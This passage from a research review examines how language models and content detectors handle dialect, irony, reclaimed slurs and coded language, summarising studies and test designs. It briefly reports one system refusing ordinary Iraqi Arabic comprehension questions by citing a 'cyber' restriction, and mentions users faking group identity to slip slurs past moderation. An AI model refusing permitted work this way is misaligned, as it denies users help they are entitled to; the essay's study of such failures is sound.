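| Logic | 63.8% | 62.0% | 3.8 points |

Missing knowledge of AAE can't explain the whole drop, because prompts that taught GPT-4 Turbo no grammar still improved its accuracy. When the researchers told the model that questions might come in different dialects, all equally valid, its accuracy on the AAE exam questions rose from 71.8% to 74.8%. A longer prompt that combined several such instructions raised it to 78.8%, compared with 83.6% in standard English.

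The researchers also had the models explain their answers in standard English. The explanations for AAE questions used simpler language and more social and positive words. This may reflect a condescending assumption about the person asking, which a model can make even when it interprets the question correctly. It may also come from matching an informal tone.

In *That Ain't Right*, Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared AAE with West African Pidgin English, which has an estimated 140 million speakers. They translated 100 factual questions into each variety with software and had a speaker review the translations. One Pidgin question used the phrase "wetin na one other factor", where "wetin" means "what", to ask about another factor pushing the Amazon rainforest towards a tipping point. Three human raters marked the answers.

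| Share of wrong answers | Standard English | AAE | West African Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45% | 48% | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 57% | 64% |
| Grok 2 | 56% | 55% | 69% |

AAE made almost no difference in this study. The increases for Pidgin were statistically significant for GPT-4o-mini and Grok 2, but the study made six comparisons, and only Grok 2's result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The models were also marked wrong on about half of the standard English questions, partly because some reference answers were out of date. So the study is weak evidence about the size of the gap.

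Its more useful observation is that the models rarely said they didn't understand a question when they misread it. In a question about NASA that began with "Chai", a West African exclamation, one model took the word for the name of a scientist. A model that noticed the unfamiliar word could have asked what it meant. Coggins and colleagues want future tests to score understanding separately from correctness, because a model can understand a question and still not know the answer.

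The two studies disagree about AAE, probably in part because they differ in size. A test with 100 questions could easily miss a real drop of several points. The studies also changed the wording to different degrees. "What else pushin' the Amazon rainforest toward a tipping point?" is barely different from standard English, whereas Zhou and colleagues changed the question and all of its answer options. The models in both studies are well behind the best of late 2026, and current models may lose fewer points.

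### Harsher ratings side by side

Kondapally and colleagues tested whether models judge AAE more harshly when they can compare it directly with standard English, as they might when ranking job applicants. They used 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with a standard English version that a human annotator wrote. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness.

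The models rated the AAE versions worse on nearly every trait even when given one tweet at a time. Each gap is the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A gap of 0.5 counts as a medium effect and 0.8 as a large one. For "articulate", the gap was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models. When DeepSeek-V3 was given both versions together, its gaps grew by 52% on average, and the number of traits with a gap above 0.5 rose from eight to eleven. But in some other versions of Llama, showing the tweets together did not consistently widen the gap.

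Some of the largest gaps were on "articulate", "incoherent" and "unsophisticated", and these gaps are the hardest to interpret. A model that can't follow a tweet might reasonably call it incoherent. Its rating would then reflect poor understanding as well as prejudice against the writer, and the study has no comprehension question to separate the two. Gaps on "lazy" or "rude" are better evidence of prejudice.

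In the side-by-side test, telling DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model which tweet was in AAE made their ratings more unequal. Zhou and colleagues found a different effect from naming the dialect. The models and prompts differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a label can help a model understand AAE and also lead it to rate the writer less favorably. A developer who adds such a label should measure both effects.

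### Dialect as a warning sign

*DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors of harmful content on 50 English dialects, from Appalachian to Singaporean. It covered only disinformation, so the detectors had to label each text as real or fake. The researchers produced about 195,000 texts by converting standard English texts into each dialect, using software with 189 grammatical rules.

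Ten of the detectors were small programs trained for this task. On human-written texts, most of them lost between 1.4 and 3.6 points on F1, a score that combines how much disinformation a detector catches with how often its alarms are right. The average loss was small, but the errors that dialect introduced were mostly false alarms. Among the cases that a detector judged correctly in standard English but wrongly in dialect, 27,020 were true texts flagged as fake and 4,169 were fake texts it missed. Tweets made up a third of the test texts but 72% of the false alarms, probably because a few dialect forms make up a larger share of a short text.

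Those counts may make the problem look more one-sided than it is. Error rates show that detectors trained only on standard English also became worse at catching disinformation in 33 of the 50 dialects. They can therefore flag a community's honest posts while missing more of the false claims written in its dialect.

Dialect can also trigger a model's safety restrictions. *Mizan* (2026) tested 27 systems on Iraqi Arabic, and one refused 6 of 50 comprehension questions, citing a restriction on "cyber" content. It refused none in Modern Standard Arabic, and the other 26 systems refused nothing. The system that refused answered nearly all of the remaining Iraqi questions correctly, so it evidently understood the dialect. Counting every refusal as abstention would credit it with caution, although nothing suggests that it was unsure what the words meant. Testers should therefore record the reason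 a model gives for refusing.

### Dialect that nobody speaks

Most of these results depend on dialect text that software produced. Software is cheap and can convert thousands of questions into dialect in a day, but readers can mistake its errors for the model's.

A conversion rule may change the meaning of a sentence. The instructions Zhou and colleagues gave their converter include habitual "be", with the example that "he is in his house" becomes "he be in his house". The original normally means that he is there now, while the AAE version normally means that he is usually there. If a test asks where the man is now, a model that understands AAE will answer the two versions differently. The answer key is the same for both, so it will mark the model's answer to the AAE version wrong.

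To check their conversions, the researchers had a model turn 100 of the AAE questions back into standard English. On average, three judges, one of them GPT-4 Turbo, found no change of meaning in 93.7%. If the other 6.3% all turned right answers into wrong ones, accuracy would fall by 6.3 points. That could account for the whole average drop on logic questions, but not for GPT-4 Turbo's 14.2-point drop in social science. The check may also have missed some errors, because a model can often restore the intended meaning of an odd sentence when converting it back.

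Converted text can also keep its meaning but sound unlike anything a real speaker would write. One exam question asked which statement about a "remote procedure call", a way for one computer to run a program on another, was true. The converter produced "Which one 'bout remote procedure call hold weight?" and changed an option about calling procedures in a different language to "can't holler at procedures made in a foreign language". AAE speakers rated a sample of the converted sentences 7.97 out of 10 for realism, but there were only three raters. A real student who speaks AAE would probably keep the technical wording of an exam question, so a model's trouble with "holler at" is weak evidence of how well it would serve that student.

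The rule-based texts in *DIA-HARM* are often worse. "I voted with Trump on trade" became "She voted Trump trade", which changes the subject and might not be true. A sentence that began "experts say issues such as vaccine safety" became "expert them says issue them such vaccine safety". On the study's measure of how many changes match documented dialect features, the human-written texts averaged about 0.20 out of 1.

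Lucas and colleagues argue that their results are a lower bound because real dialect also differs in vocabulary and style, so detectors should do even worse on it. They add that native speakers accepted over 95% of the software's changes in earlier work. But errors like "She voted Trump trade" could make the results too pessimistic, because a detector may be reacting to broken sentences that no speaker would write. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without a dataset of disinformation written by speakers of these dialects, which the researchers say does not yet exist.

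Asking a model to write AAE freely brings other problems. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) had three models write interviews and tweets in AAE, then compared them with 272 recorded interviews with AAE speakers and about 111,000 tweets. They counted seven grammatical features in each collection. The table gives three of them, as uses per 10,000 interview sentences.

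| Feature | People | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 27B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | 30 | 14 | 5 | 11 |
| "Ain't" | 85 | 159 | 254 | 1 |
| Double negatives ("don't have no") | 515 | 231 | 188 | 23 |

The models mostly underused AAE grammar, but two of them greatly overused "ain't", perhaps the feature that outsiders know best. They also rarely used the features with the same subjects as people did. The invented interviews were full of poverty, absent fathers and escape through basketball or the army. The interview prompt named the speaker's race and city without asking for AAE, which may explain some of the shortfall. The tweet prompt did ask for AAE, but the models still differed widely. Compared with people, Llama used habitual "be" about a tenth as often and GPT-4o-mini used it twice as often.

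Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, reached a more favourable result. They showed three models two to five real examples of African American English (AAE) and asked them to continue the beginning of a real interview answer or tweet. Black American annotators rated the continuations about as authentic as the human originals, and did not find them mocking.

Both findings can be true, because a single continuation can sound natural even if a thousand of them together contain too few double negatives. Real examples probably also helped the continuations sound natural. The missing features are a serious problem for anyone who uses a model to write a test. If the model avoids the forms it handles badly, the test will leave them out and be too easy.

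Speech collected from speakers avoids these faults, but the features being tested can be rare. At 30 uses per 10,000 sentences, a random sample of 1,000 interview sentences would contain about three cases of habitual "be", so testers have to search for them. Testers also need a standard English version of each sentence. Kondapally and colleagues took their pairs from an earlier dataset, in which online workers wrote standard versions of real AAE tweets. Deas and colleagues also started from text by AAE speakers. This is better than translating standard English into AAE because the dialect text stays genuine. But any online workers who didn't know AAE could have put their own misreadings into the standard versions. Speakers of both varieties should write these versions, and other speakers should check them.

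The label "African American English" (AAE) covers many ways of speaking. Lucas and colleagues split it into earlier, rural and urban forms, and found that rural AAE was among the dialects with the most false alarms, while urban AAE was not in the top five. The interviews that Dunlap and McCoy used come mainly from the eastern United States, and the tweets they used were selected by a program that guesses which users write in AAE. None of this would prepare a model to interpret the posts by Chicago teenagers that Patton and colleagues studied. A test should name the place, age group and source of its speech, and report results for each group separately.

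### Confidence on dialect text

None of these studies asked a model how confident it was in its reading of a dialect passage and then checked that confidence against the correct reading, though three recorded something close.

Zhou and colleagues asked the models 63 of their questions ten times each and measured how much the answers varied using entropy, which is zero when all ten answers agree and rises as they spread over more options. For GPT-4 Turbo, entropy rose from 0.54 in standard English to 0.90 in AAE, while accuracy on these questions fell from 88% to 76%. All seven models were less consistent in AAE. This is mildly encouraging, because a confidence score computed from repeated answers would probably fall on AAE. But the researchers did not test whether the answers varied most on the questions the models got wrong, as they would have to for the score to separate right answers from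 wrong ones. A user who asks only once sees none of this variation. The explanations for AAE questions contained more tentative words, although Zhou and colleagues warn against reading much into such word counts. The prompt told the models to choose one of the options, so it gave them no way to abstain.

Kondapally and colleagues looked at the probability that Llama 3.1 8B assigned to each possible rating. The model sometimes gave the dialect and standard English versions of a tweet the same score for intelligence but was more confident in the score for the standard English version. These probabilities show how confident the model was in its rating, but not whether it was sure what the tweet meant.

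*DIA-HARM* has the most direct figures, and they are discouraging. When dialect led a trained detector to flag a true text as fake, its confidence was above 0.95 in 81.4% of cases. If a platform sent every case below 0.95 to a human reviewer, the reviewer would see fewer than one in five of these false alarms. The detector RoBERTa had an average confidence of 0.995 on them. In three-quarters of its errors, CT-BERT, another detector, was more confident in its wrong answer on the dialect version than in its right answer on the standard version. The garbled text does not excuse this, since a detector that could recognize text it cannot interpret should be least confident on sentences like "She voted Trump trade".

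These figures cover only the detectors' errors, so they can't show whether the detectors were even more confident when they were right. The detectors are also small classifiers that output "real" or "fake", and a chat model that can explain its reading may behave differently. Lucas and colleagues also tested six small chat models and report that some abstained on up to 98% of dialect texts. They suggest that the text was unfamiliar to the models, but they also blame a failure to follow instructions, so the abstentions don't necessarily mean that the models recognized they couldn't read the text.

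Future paired tests could fill this gap with little extra work by asking for a confidence with every answer and offering "I don't know this expression" as an option. A model that makes more mistakes in African American English should be less confident there, so lower confidence would not be a fault in itself. It is harder to tell whether confidence falls by the right amount. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) examines this question for 16 African languages and English.

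## Testing irony and reclaimed slurs with and without knowledge of the speaker

A dialect test identifies words and grammar that a model can't interpret. With irony and reclaimed slurs, a model may understand every word and still misread the passage, because the meaning depends on who wrote it and why. To test whether the model recognizes that it lacks this information, a tester can ask about the passage alone, then supply the information and ask again.

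### Withholding a fact, then supplying it

Suppose someone posts, "So glad the band played until two." The writer may have enjoyed the evening or may have been trying to sleep. A tester asks a model for the probability that the writer is complaining, then asks three more times in separate conversations, adding one fact about the writer each time. The table shows invented answers for four models.

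| Added fact | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| She lives above the bar and had an exam at eight | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| She hired the band for her wedding | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| She has a brother in Leeds | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Model A behaves as it should. Its first answer is uncertain, changes substantially when a relevant fact is added, and stays the same when the brother in Leeds is mentioned. Model B uses the relevant facts just as well, but its first answer is too confident without them. In ordinary use nobody supplies the fact, so Model B would confidently report a complaint whenever a happy guest wrote the post. Model C treats any extra detail as a sign of sarcasm. Model D reads the post as sarcastic from the start, and its answer barely changes when the wedding is mentioned.

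If the tester had added only the fact about the exam, models B and D would have looked excellent. A test therefore needs relevant facts that support opposite interpretations.

Model B's error is that its answers imply happy hosts almost never write such posts. Its probability for the post alone should equal the average of its probabilities under each possible fact, weighted by how likely each fact is. Suppose that only sleepless neighbours and happy hosts write such posts, and that neighbours are a share *s* of the writers. Then model B's answers imply 0.95 = 0.96*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = 0.99.

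The wording of a sentence can make one reading much more likely, even before the model is given any information about the speaker. Few people who write "Thanks for nothing" are grateful, so a probability of 0.5 is not always the right first answer. To judge how unsure the model should be, the tester needs to know how insiders interpret the post when they see only its text.

The added facts also should not give away the answer, as "She was annoyed" would. An irrelevant fact should describe the writer and be about as long as the relevant ones. Otherwise, the model may be reacting only to the length or form of the prompt.

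### Irony labelled by its writers

Usually only the writer of a real post knows both its intended meaning and the background fact that readers are missing. But most sarcasm datasets rely on readers' judgements or on hashtags such as #sarcasm. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own. The users also explained what made the first tweet sarcastic and rephrased it in plain words. After quality checks, the dataset held 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets.

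One tweet thanked an author for being "so entertaining" at a book signing in Edinburgh. It reads like a fan's compliment, but the writer explained that the author had berated them for supposedly lying about a flight to Singapore straight after the event. A tester could add this as a neutral fact, such as "At the signing, the author accused the writer of lying," and use the plain rephrasing of the tweet as the answer key.

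Three readers judged each of 459 tweets from the collection without this help. By majority vote, they missed 26 (30%) of the 87 tweets that the writers had meant sarcastically. Of the 111 tweets they called sarcastic, 50 were not meant that way.

In these counts, readers who called a tweet sarcastic were right 55% of the time. When they called a tweet sincere, the writer had meant it sarcastically about 7% of the time. This suggests that a model that reads tweets as well as these people did should put the probability of sarcasm at about 0.55 for tweets they called sarcastic. The figures would differ in a collection where sarcasm was more or less common than the one tweet in five here.

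The best of the seven models that Oprea and Magdy tested scored an F1 of 0.364 against the writers' labels, compared with 0.616 for the human readers. The same kind of model had scored 0.874 on tweets that an earlier team had labelled by hashtag, which shows that a model can score much higher when the labels are easier to match. All seven models were small and predate modern chat models, so their scores are weak evidence of what models can do now.

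Oprea and Magdy examined an older set of tweets from which researchers had removed hashtags such as #sarcasm before showing them to annotators. The annotators labelled 58% of the tweets that had carried a tag as not sarcastic. Some writers had probably added the tag because their words alone would not show that they were joking, but others may only have been discussing sarcasm, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!" In *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent*, Wallace, Choe and colleagues likewise found that annotators frequently needed context to judge whether a comment was ironic.

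Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, built a dataset that suits the withheld-fact test especially well. They collected 7,040 replies by describing everyday situations to 188 people and asking how they would respond. When told that a friend called Steve had given them a watering can for their birthday although they owned no plants, one person answered, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower." Participants rated how sarcastic their own replies were, and other people rated the same replies after reading the situations. A tester can hide the situation, ask a model about the reply, and then reveal the situation.

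Writers rated 31% of the replies as sarcastic and readers rated 34%, though the two groups did not always pick the same replies. Three small models learned to predict the readers' labels better than the writers'. Readers' labels depend only on the text, which a model can also see. They also combine several people's ratings, so they are probably less erratic than one writer's rating of their own reply.

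Newer models are better at spotting sarcasm, but the tests don't show whether they know when they can't. *SarcasmBench* (2024) compared eleven language models on six datasets and found that GPT-4 did best, followed by Claude 3 and ChatGPT. *RAM-SD* (2026) describes language models as the strongest sarcasm detectors, but notes that their answers vary with the wording of the prompt and that they struggle with cultural nuance. A high score shows only that a model usually picks the expected label. To find out whether it would have noticed the problem with the Edinburgh tweet, a tester would have to ask how confident it was before and after mentioning the quarrel.

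### One post with two possible authors

With reclaimed slurs, the missing fact is often whether the writer belongs to the group that the word refers to. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) ran the closest existing version of the withheld-fact test in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*. They started with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. From these, they picked tweets that used an anti-LGBTQ+ slur, apparently without contempt, but that the toxicity detector Detoxify rated as highly toxic. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, then filled the blanks with eight different words, from "queer", which many people now use neutrally, to words that remain deeply offensive. They named the resulting dataset QueerReclaimLex.

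Six gender-queer annotators (the term here covers transgender and non-binary people) judged the posts, with two assigned to each post. They judged each post first as if its author belonged to the group and then as if the author did not, answering "harmful", "not harmful" or "uncertain" each time. They also marked whether the text itself implied an in-group author, as when a tweet about gender-queer people includes the words "some of us".

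The annotators judged 15.5% of the posts harmful if an insider wrote them and 82.4% harmful if an outsider did. Some of this gap comes from the definition of harm the researchers gave them, which counted using a slur contemptuously as harmful only when an outsider did it. Causing fear of injury counted as harmful whoever did it.

Whether a post was harmful also depended on how the writer used the slur. Insiders' posts were more likely to be harmful when the writer applied the slur to someone else. Outsiders' posts were less likely to be harmful when the writer was quoting, discussing or objecting to a slur. In such cases the annotators chose "uncertain" more often for outsiders than for insiders (221 times against 82), probably because an outsider's purpose mattered more.

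Dorn and colleagues tested Detoxify, Google's Perspective detector and three language models (GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral). All are far behind the models of late 2026. The language models received three prompts. The basic prompt contained the definition of harm and the post. The identity prompt added a sentence saying whether the author belonged to the group. The third prompt also included four worked examples with step-by-step reasoning from the author's identity to a harm score.

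The table compares the basic prompt with the third prompt for posts by insiders. "Correct flags" is the share of flagged posts that annotators also judged harmful, and "harm caught" is the share of harmful posts that the model flagged.

| Model | Correct flags, basic prompt | Correct flags, identity and examples | Harm caught, basic prompt | Harm caught, identity and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
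| GPT-3.5 | 18% | 31% | 97% | 90% |
| LLaMA 2 | 19% | 40% | 90% | 78% |
| Mistral | 24% | 32% | 65% | 28% |

Stating the author's identity without the examples helped only GPT-3.5, whose F1 on insiders' posts rose from about 0.30 to 0.39. Adding the examples raised it to 0.47, and raised LLaMA 2's from 0.30 to 0.53. So LLaMA 2 could use the author's identity, but only when given the examples. Mistral's F1 fell to 0.30 with the examples because it became more lenient and missed most of the harmful posts. Chance and Chang saw ShieldGemma become more lenient in a similar way.

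Stating the author's identity raised GPT-3.5's F1 on outsiders' posts from 0.72 to 0.81. This is far higher than its F1 on insiders' posts, but the gap doesn't show that GPT-3.5 understood outsiders better, because F1 depends heavily on the share of posts that are harmful. Given the share the annotators labeled harmful, a program that flagged every post would score about 0.27 on insiders' posts and 0.90 on outsiders' posts.

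Models scored lowest on the 464 posts that both annotators judged, from the text, to be written by an insider. No model exceeded an F1 of 0.24 on these posts with any prompt. This figure is also hard to interpret on its own, because the reported results imply that only 15 of the 464 posts were harmful, so even a moderate number of false alarms would make F1 very low.

LLaMA 2's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 200 of the 449 harmless posts with the basic prompt, and about as many when the prompt stated that the author was an insider. The worked examples cut this to about 70. GPT-3.5's false alarms fell from about 265 to about 160 when it was told that the author was an insider. A phrase like "some of us" in these posts had already revealed that the author was an insider, so neither model was making much use of that clue.

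The models seem to have relied on the slur itself. With the basic prompt, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's harm scores, but at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels. Its influence on the models shrank as the prompts supplied more context. The test was also harder because the researchers chose tweets that Detoxify rated as toxic. This guaranteed that Detoxify would do badly, and it probably lowered the scores of other detectors that react to the same words.

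With the basic prompt in QueerReclaimLex, a model gave each post one score, which the researchers compared with both the insider label and the outsider label. When those labels differ, one score can't match both, and the best answer without knowing the author may be that it depends on who wrote the post. The study did not test whether the models could recognize that they lacked this information.

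A tester could fill this gap with the existing labels by selecting posts that annotators judged harmless from an insider and harmful from an outsider, and whose text doesn't reveal which kind of author wrote them. A good model should be unsure about these posts when it is told nothing about the author. It should become confident that a post is harmless when told the author is an insider, and that it is harmful when told the author is an outsider. It should remain unsure when told something irrelevant, such as that the author owns a bicycle.

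### Facts that should change little

In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing how irrelevant facts about a speaker affect models' judgements. They asked four models whether 3,000 online statements were hateful, then asked again after adding a phrase such as "The Indian person said", using five ethnicities in all. A speaker's ethnicity can affect what a slur means but should be irrelevant to most statements.

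GPT-4 Turbo changed its verdict on about 2% of the statements. The much smaller Llama 3 8B changed 24% of its verdicts when the phrase described the speaker as African American and about 13% when it described the speaker as British. So perhaps half of the changes for African American speakers would have happened with any such phrase. The study didn't include a neutral phrase, such as "The tall person said", which would have helped to separate the effect of ethnicity from the effect of a longer prompt.

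Malik and colleagues also had a model rewrite the statements in each group's dialect. The rewrites changed 8% to 11% of GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts. As with other machine-made dialect, some rewrites changed the meaning. In the British version of a statement about shooting children, the speaker recommends a "bashing" instead.

Profile descriptions are a more realistic source of facts about a speaker, but many are irrelevant. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in 4,983 posts in Italian, Spanish and English. For Italian and Spanish, teams could enter one system that used only the post and another that also used the author's profile. Of the 24 systems with a score for both versions, 15 did worse with the profile, although the organisers had expected profiles to help. On the competition's F1 scale of 0 to 1,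 the largest gain was about 0.03 and the largest loss was 0.15.

One team blamed profiles such as "Music lover" or "Madrid", which reveal nothing about how the writer uses a slur. A system that could separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones would have ignored them. Most of the entries were small models that the teams had trained for this task. One team used Claude 4.5 Haiku, a more capable chat model, and its score was 0.013 higher with profiles in Italian and 0.011 lower in Spanish. Both changes are small, so even if some profiles did identify the writer as gay or trans, the model apparently gained little from them.

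The design of the test set may be part of the explanation. In *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE*, Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza (2026) describe a simple program that counted words and letter sequences and came second on the Italian posts. It scored 0.896 without the profile and 0.883 with it. According to the organisers' counts, some spellings of one Italian slur appeared only in reclaimed uses, while 451 of the 456 posts containing "trans" were not reclaimed. A program could therefore do well with little information about the speaker, by memorising which words usually went with which label. A test of missing context should include each word about equally often in reclaimed and non-reclaimed uses.

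### Insiders often can't identify the speaker

Research on queer slang suggests that text is an unreliable guide to who is speaking, even for people who know the slang, so a system that needs to identify the speaker might guess wrong. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 harmless sentences containing more than 500 slang terms from over 20 queer communities. The sentences came from Reddit, podcasts, and film and television subtitles.

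One of the researchers labelled most of the sentences, and 33 volunteers with a range of genders and sexualities then checked about an eighth of the collection. Three-quarters of the volunteers were confident that they understood queer slang. The volunteers' agreement with the researcher, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.79 on whether a term had its slang meaning, 0.66 on whether a sentence was harmful, and only 0.22 on whether the author belonged to the group.

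The guidelines include the example "I went to a bear bar yesterday, and had a lot of fun!" A "bear" is usually a large, hairy gay man. The guidelines suggest that the sentence implies an in-group author, but a bear's sister could also have written it. The form made agreement harder too, since annotators had to choose between "yes", "implied" and "unclear", among other options, and the volunteers saw an unusually large share of sensitive sentences. These difficulties may explain some of the disagreement, but a single sentence often doesn't show whether its author belongs to the group.

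This makes it useful to ask a model separately about the slang in each sentence and about the sentence's author. People who know the slang mostly agree on what a term means, so a model that has learned it can justifiably be confident about the meaning. If the same model gives a 95% probability that the author of the bar sentence is gay, it is overconfident, because the sentence doesn't reveal the author's sexuality.

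The model also recognises some slang terms less reliably than others. Veloso and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini to sort nearly 198,000 candidate sentences, many of which used words such as "mother" or "read" in their ordinary senses. Its overall F1 against the researchers' judgements was 0.78, but it scored below 0.7 on 23% of the terms.

They also measured how well 25 versions of a small language model, each trained on a different mixture of text, could predict the sentences. All 25 did worse on slang from Black and Latine queer communities than on slang that the sources did not link to an ethnic group. Non-binary and drag slang were also harder to predict than other queer slang. Poor prediction suggests that a model may misunderstand the slang but doesn't prove it, because a model can understand a rare word it would never have predicted.

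Further training on the collection reduced the prediction error of another small model, OLMo-1B, from 1.61 to 1.34 bits per byte of text. The model also showed less bias against queer people on a separate test. However, the researchers divided the sentences at random into training and test sets, so the same terms could appear in both. They didn't check whether the model could now explain the terms, or whether it had become less confident about those it still couldn't explain. Training on slang also can't give a model information about who wrote a particular sentence.

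### Faked and private identities

If the speaker's identity matters, a moderation system could ask for it or look for it in the user's profile, but people can lie. A hostile user could add "as a gay man" to a profile, hoping the system will let a slur through.

The usefulness of a speaker's claim to belong to a group depends on how often outsiders fake it. Suppose that 80% of the people who use a certain slur on a forum belong to the group, and that members claim membership in 30% of their posts and outsiders in 3% of theirs. A member's post is then ten times as likely to include the claim as an outsider's, so seeing the claim raises the probability of membership from 80% to about 98%. But if outsiders learn that the claim works and start making it in 30% of their posts, seeing it leaves the probability at 80%. A model should treat a claim about identity as evidence that can lose its value,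 and the platform should check from time to time whether it has.

A post can be harmful even when its writer truthfully claims to belong to the group. The annotators of QueerReclaimLex judged about one in six posts by insiders harmful, usually because the writer had aimed the slur at another person. A blanket exemption for insiders would leave the targets of such posts unprotected.

Privacy is the more serious objection. Dorn and colleagues point out that publicly classifying someone as trans or non-binary can harm them, especially if they hide it for their safety. A system that guesses users' sexuality to protect their posts would also create a list of people labeled as gay. In a country that punishes homosexuality, that list could harm them far more than a wrongly deleted post.

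Guessing the speaker's identity has also helped little so far. One team in the competition that Ferrando and colleagues ran trained a model to estimate whether each author was LGBTQ+ and used the estimate to judge the slurs. Its best entries scored 0.856 in Italian and 0.695 in Spanish. The organisers' baseline, an ordinary model given the profile along with the post, scored 0.898 and 0.697.

Neither objection rules out the withheld-fact test. The tester can invent the speaker, or use facts that a real writer has agreed to share. Oprea and Magdy told contributors that they would publish only tweet IDs, so that contributors could withdraw a tweet from public view by deleting it. They shared the text and the explanations only with researchers who agreed to protect the contributors' privacy.

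In actual use, a system often doesn't need to know the speaker's identity. The rest of the exchange may show that two friends are teasing each other or that the target has asked the writer to stop. An exchange is harder to fake than a profile because it includes another person's replies, and the system doesn't have to record anyone's sexuality to use it. When the exchange is unavailable, the model can give a conditional answer, such as "From a member of the group this would probably be affectionate, and from an outsider it would probably be an insult."

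When a model gives a conditional answer, the platform still has to decide whether to remove the post, but a human reviewer can use the answer to work out what to look for.

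## Testing coded language and new slang

Unlike most people who use a reclaimed slur among friends, a writer who uses coded language wants outsiders to miss the meaning, or at least to be unable to prove it. In a 2019 speech, the US senator Josh Hawley attacked "the cosmopolitan elite" and called for an end to "the cosmopolitan experiment". Most people take "cosmopolitan" to mean worldly or well travelled, but antisemites also use it to mean Jewish. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) presents the speech as an example of a dog whistle.

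Most uses of "cosmopolitan" are innocent, such as describing a city or naming a cocktail, so a detector that reacted to the word alone would mostly produce false positives. Hawley never said "Jewish", so he can deny attacking Jews whether or not he meant to. A model should report that some listeners will hear an attack on Jews, and that the words alone don't establish what the speaker intended.

Codes also stop working once outsiders learn them. In 1988 an advertisement supporting George H. W. Bush's presidential campaign featured Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed violent crimes while on temporary release. His name became a way to appeal to racial fear without mentioning race. Critics soon called the advertisement racist. The politicians who mentioned Horton in Congress in 1988 were very conservative, but those who mentioned him soon afterward were more liberal on average.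 A model that knew only the 1988 use would misread later speeches.

### Asking for the hidden meaning

Mendelsohn and colleagues collected 340 dog whistles, most of them American, and asked GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, what each one meant. When the prompt neither defined "dog whistle" nor hinted at a secret, only 8.5% of the answers contained the hidden meaning. This rose to 29.6% when the prompt included the word "secretly", 43.7% when it included a definition, and 54.3% when it included both. GPT-3 had evidently learned many hidden meanings that it gave only when the prompt suggested there was one. It also did much better on terms from mainstream politics (56.0%) than on terms from the internet (29.4%).

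GPT-3 is long obsolete, but a new test could easily repeat this one's flaw. The test included only terms with hidden meanings, so a model that also invented sinister meanings for ordinary words would have lost no marks for it.

In a small trial, the researchers also found that GPT-4 correctly said the message "Did you see Kyle?" signalled white supremacy but made up a false reason. The message is a white supremacist joke because "see Kyle" sounds like "Sieg Heil". A tester should therefore mark the explanation as well as the verdict, and ask the model separately how confident it is in each.

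Seeing a term in use can help a model a great deal. In *IYKYK*, the study of extremists' in-group language, Llama 3.3 defined words from a forum for incels, men who call themselves involuntarily celibate and often blame women for it. Experts judged 44.7% of the definitions correct when the prompt contained only the word and a description of in-group language, and 90.3% when it also named the forum and included ten posts that used the word. Misreadings can be serious. In one post, Llama took "roping", the forum's word for suicide, to mean forming romantic relationships.

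Another of the study's tests asked models whether a word belonged to the group's language. When given the example posts, most models recognised more of the real in-group words but also mislabelled more of the ordinary words as in-group. The extremist content of the posts may have made ordinary words look suspicious.

### Separating coded uses from innocent ones

In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) gave models a term, its coded meaning and about ten sentences, and asked which sentences used the coded sense. For example, "soy" usually refers to a food, but it can also be an insult for men the speaker considers weak and liberal. The researchers asked each question several times and kept only the answers that never changed. On a test of 124 sentences, 95.7% of those that GPT-4 called coded in all three runs were coded.

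The researchers then applied this method to 100,000 passages from Reddit and the US Congress that contained a known dog whistle. GPT-4 labelled 16,550 of them as coded every time, and these became the Silent Signals dataset. When the researchers checked 400 by hand, only 85.3% were right. The figure rises to 89.4% if it includes coded uses whose meaning was missing from the glossary, such as "terrorists" for liberals. Most of the remaining errors were passages whose speakers referred to a code without endorsing it. In one, a congresswoman warned that people in the Muslim world feared the campaign against terrorism would become a war on Islam.

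A confidence score based on agreement would be 1.0 for each of these passages, even though the model got about one in seven wrong, because asking again can't expose a mistake the model makes every time. The fall from 95.7% to 85.3% may also be due to the real passages containing a larger share of innocent uses than the test did.

Kruk and colleagues also asked 62 online workers whether each of 100 sentences contained a dog whistle. Half of the sentences did. The workers were right 66.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% for Gemini when its prompt included a few examples. So a model can beat the general public at this task, but the public are the outsiders whom dog whistles are meant to fool. The study didn't compare the models with experts.

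### Finding codes that nobody has listed

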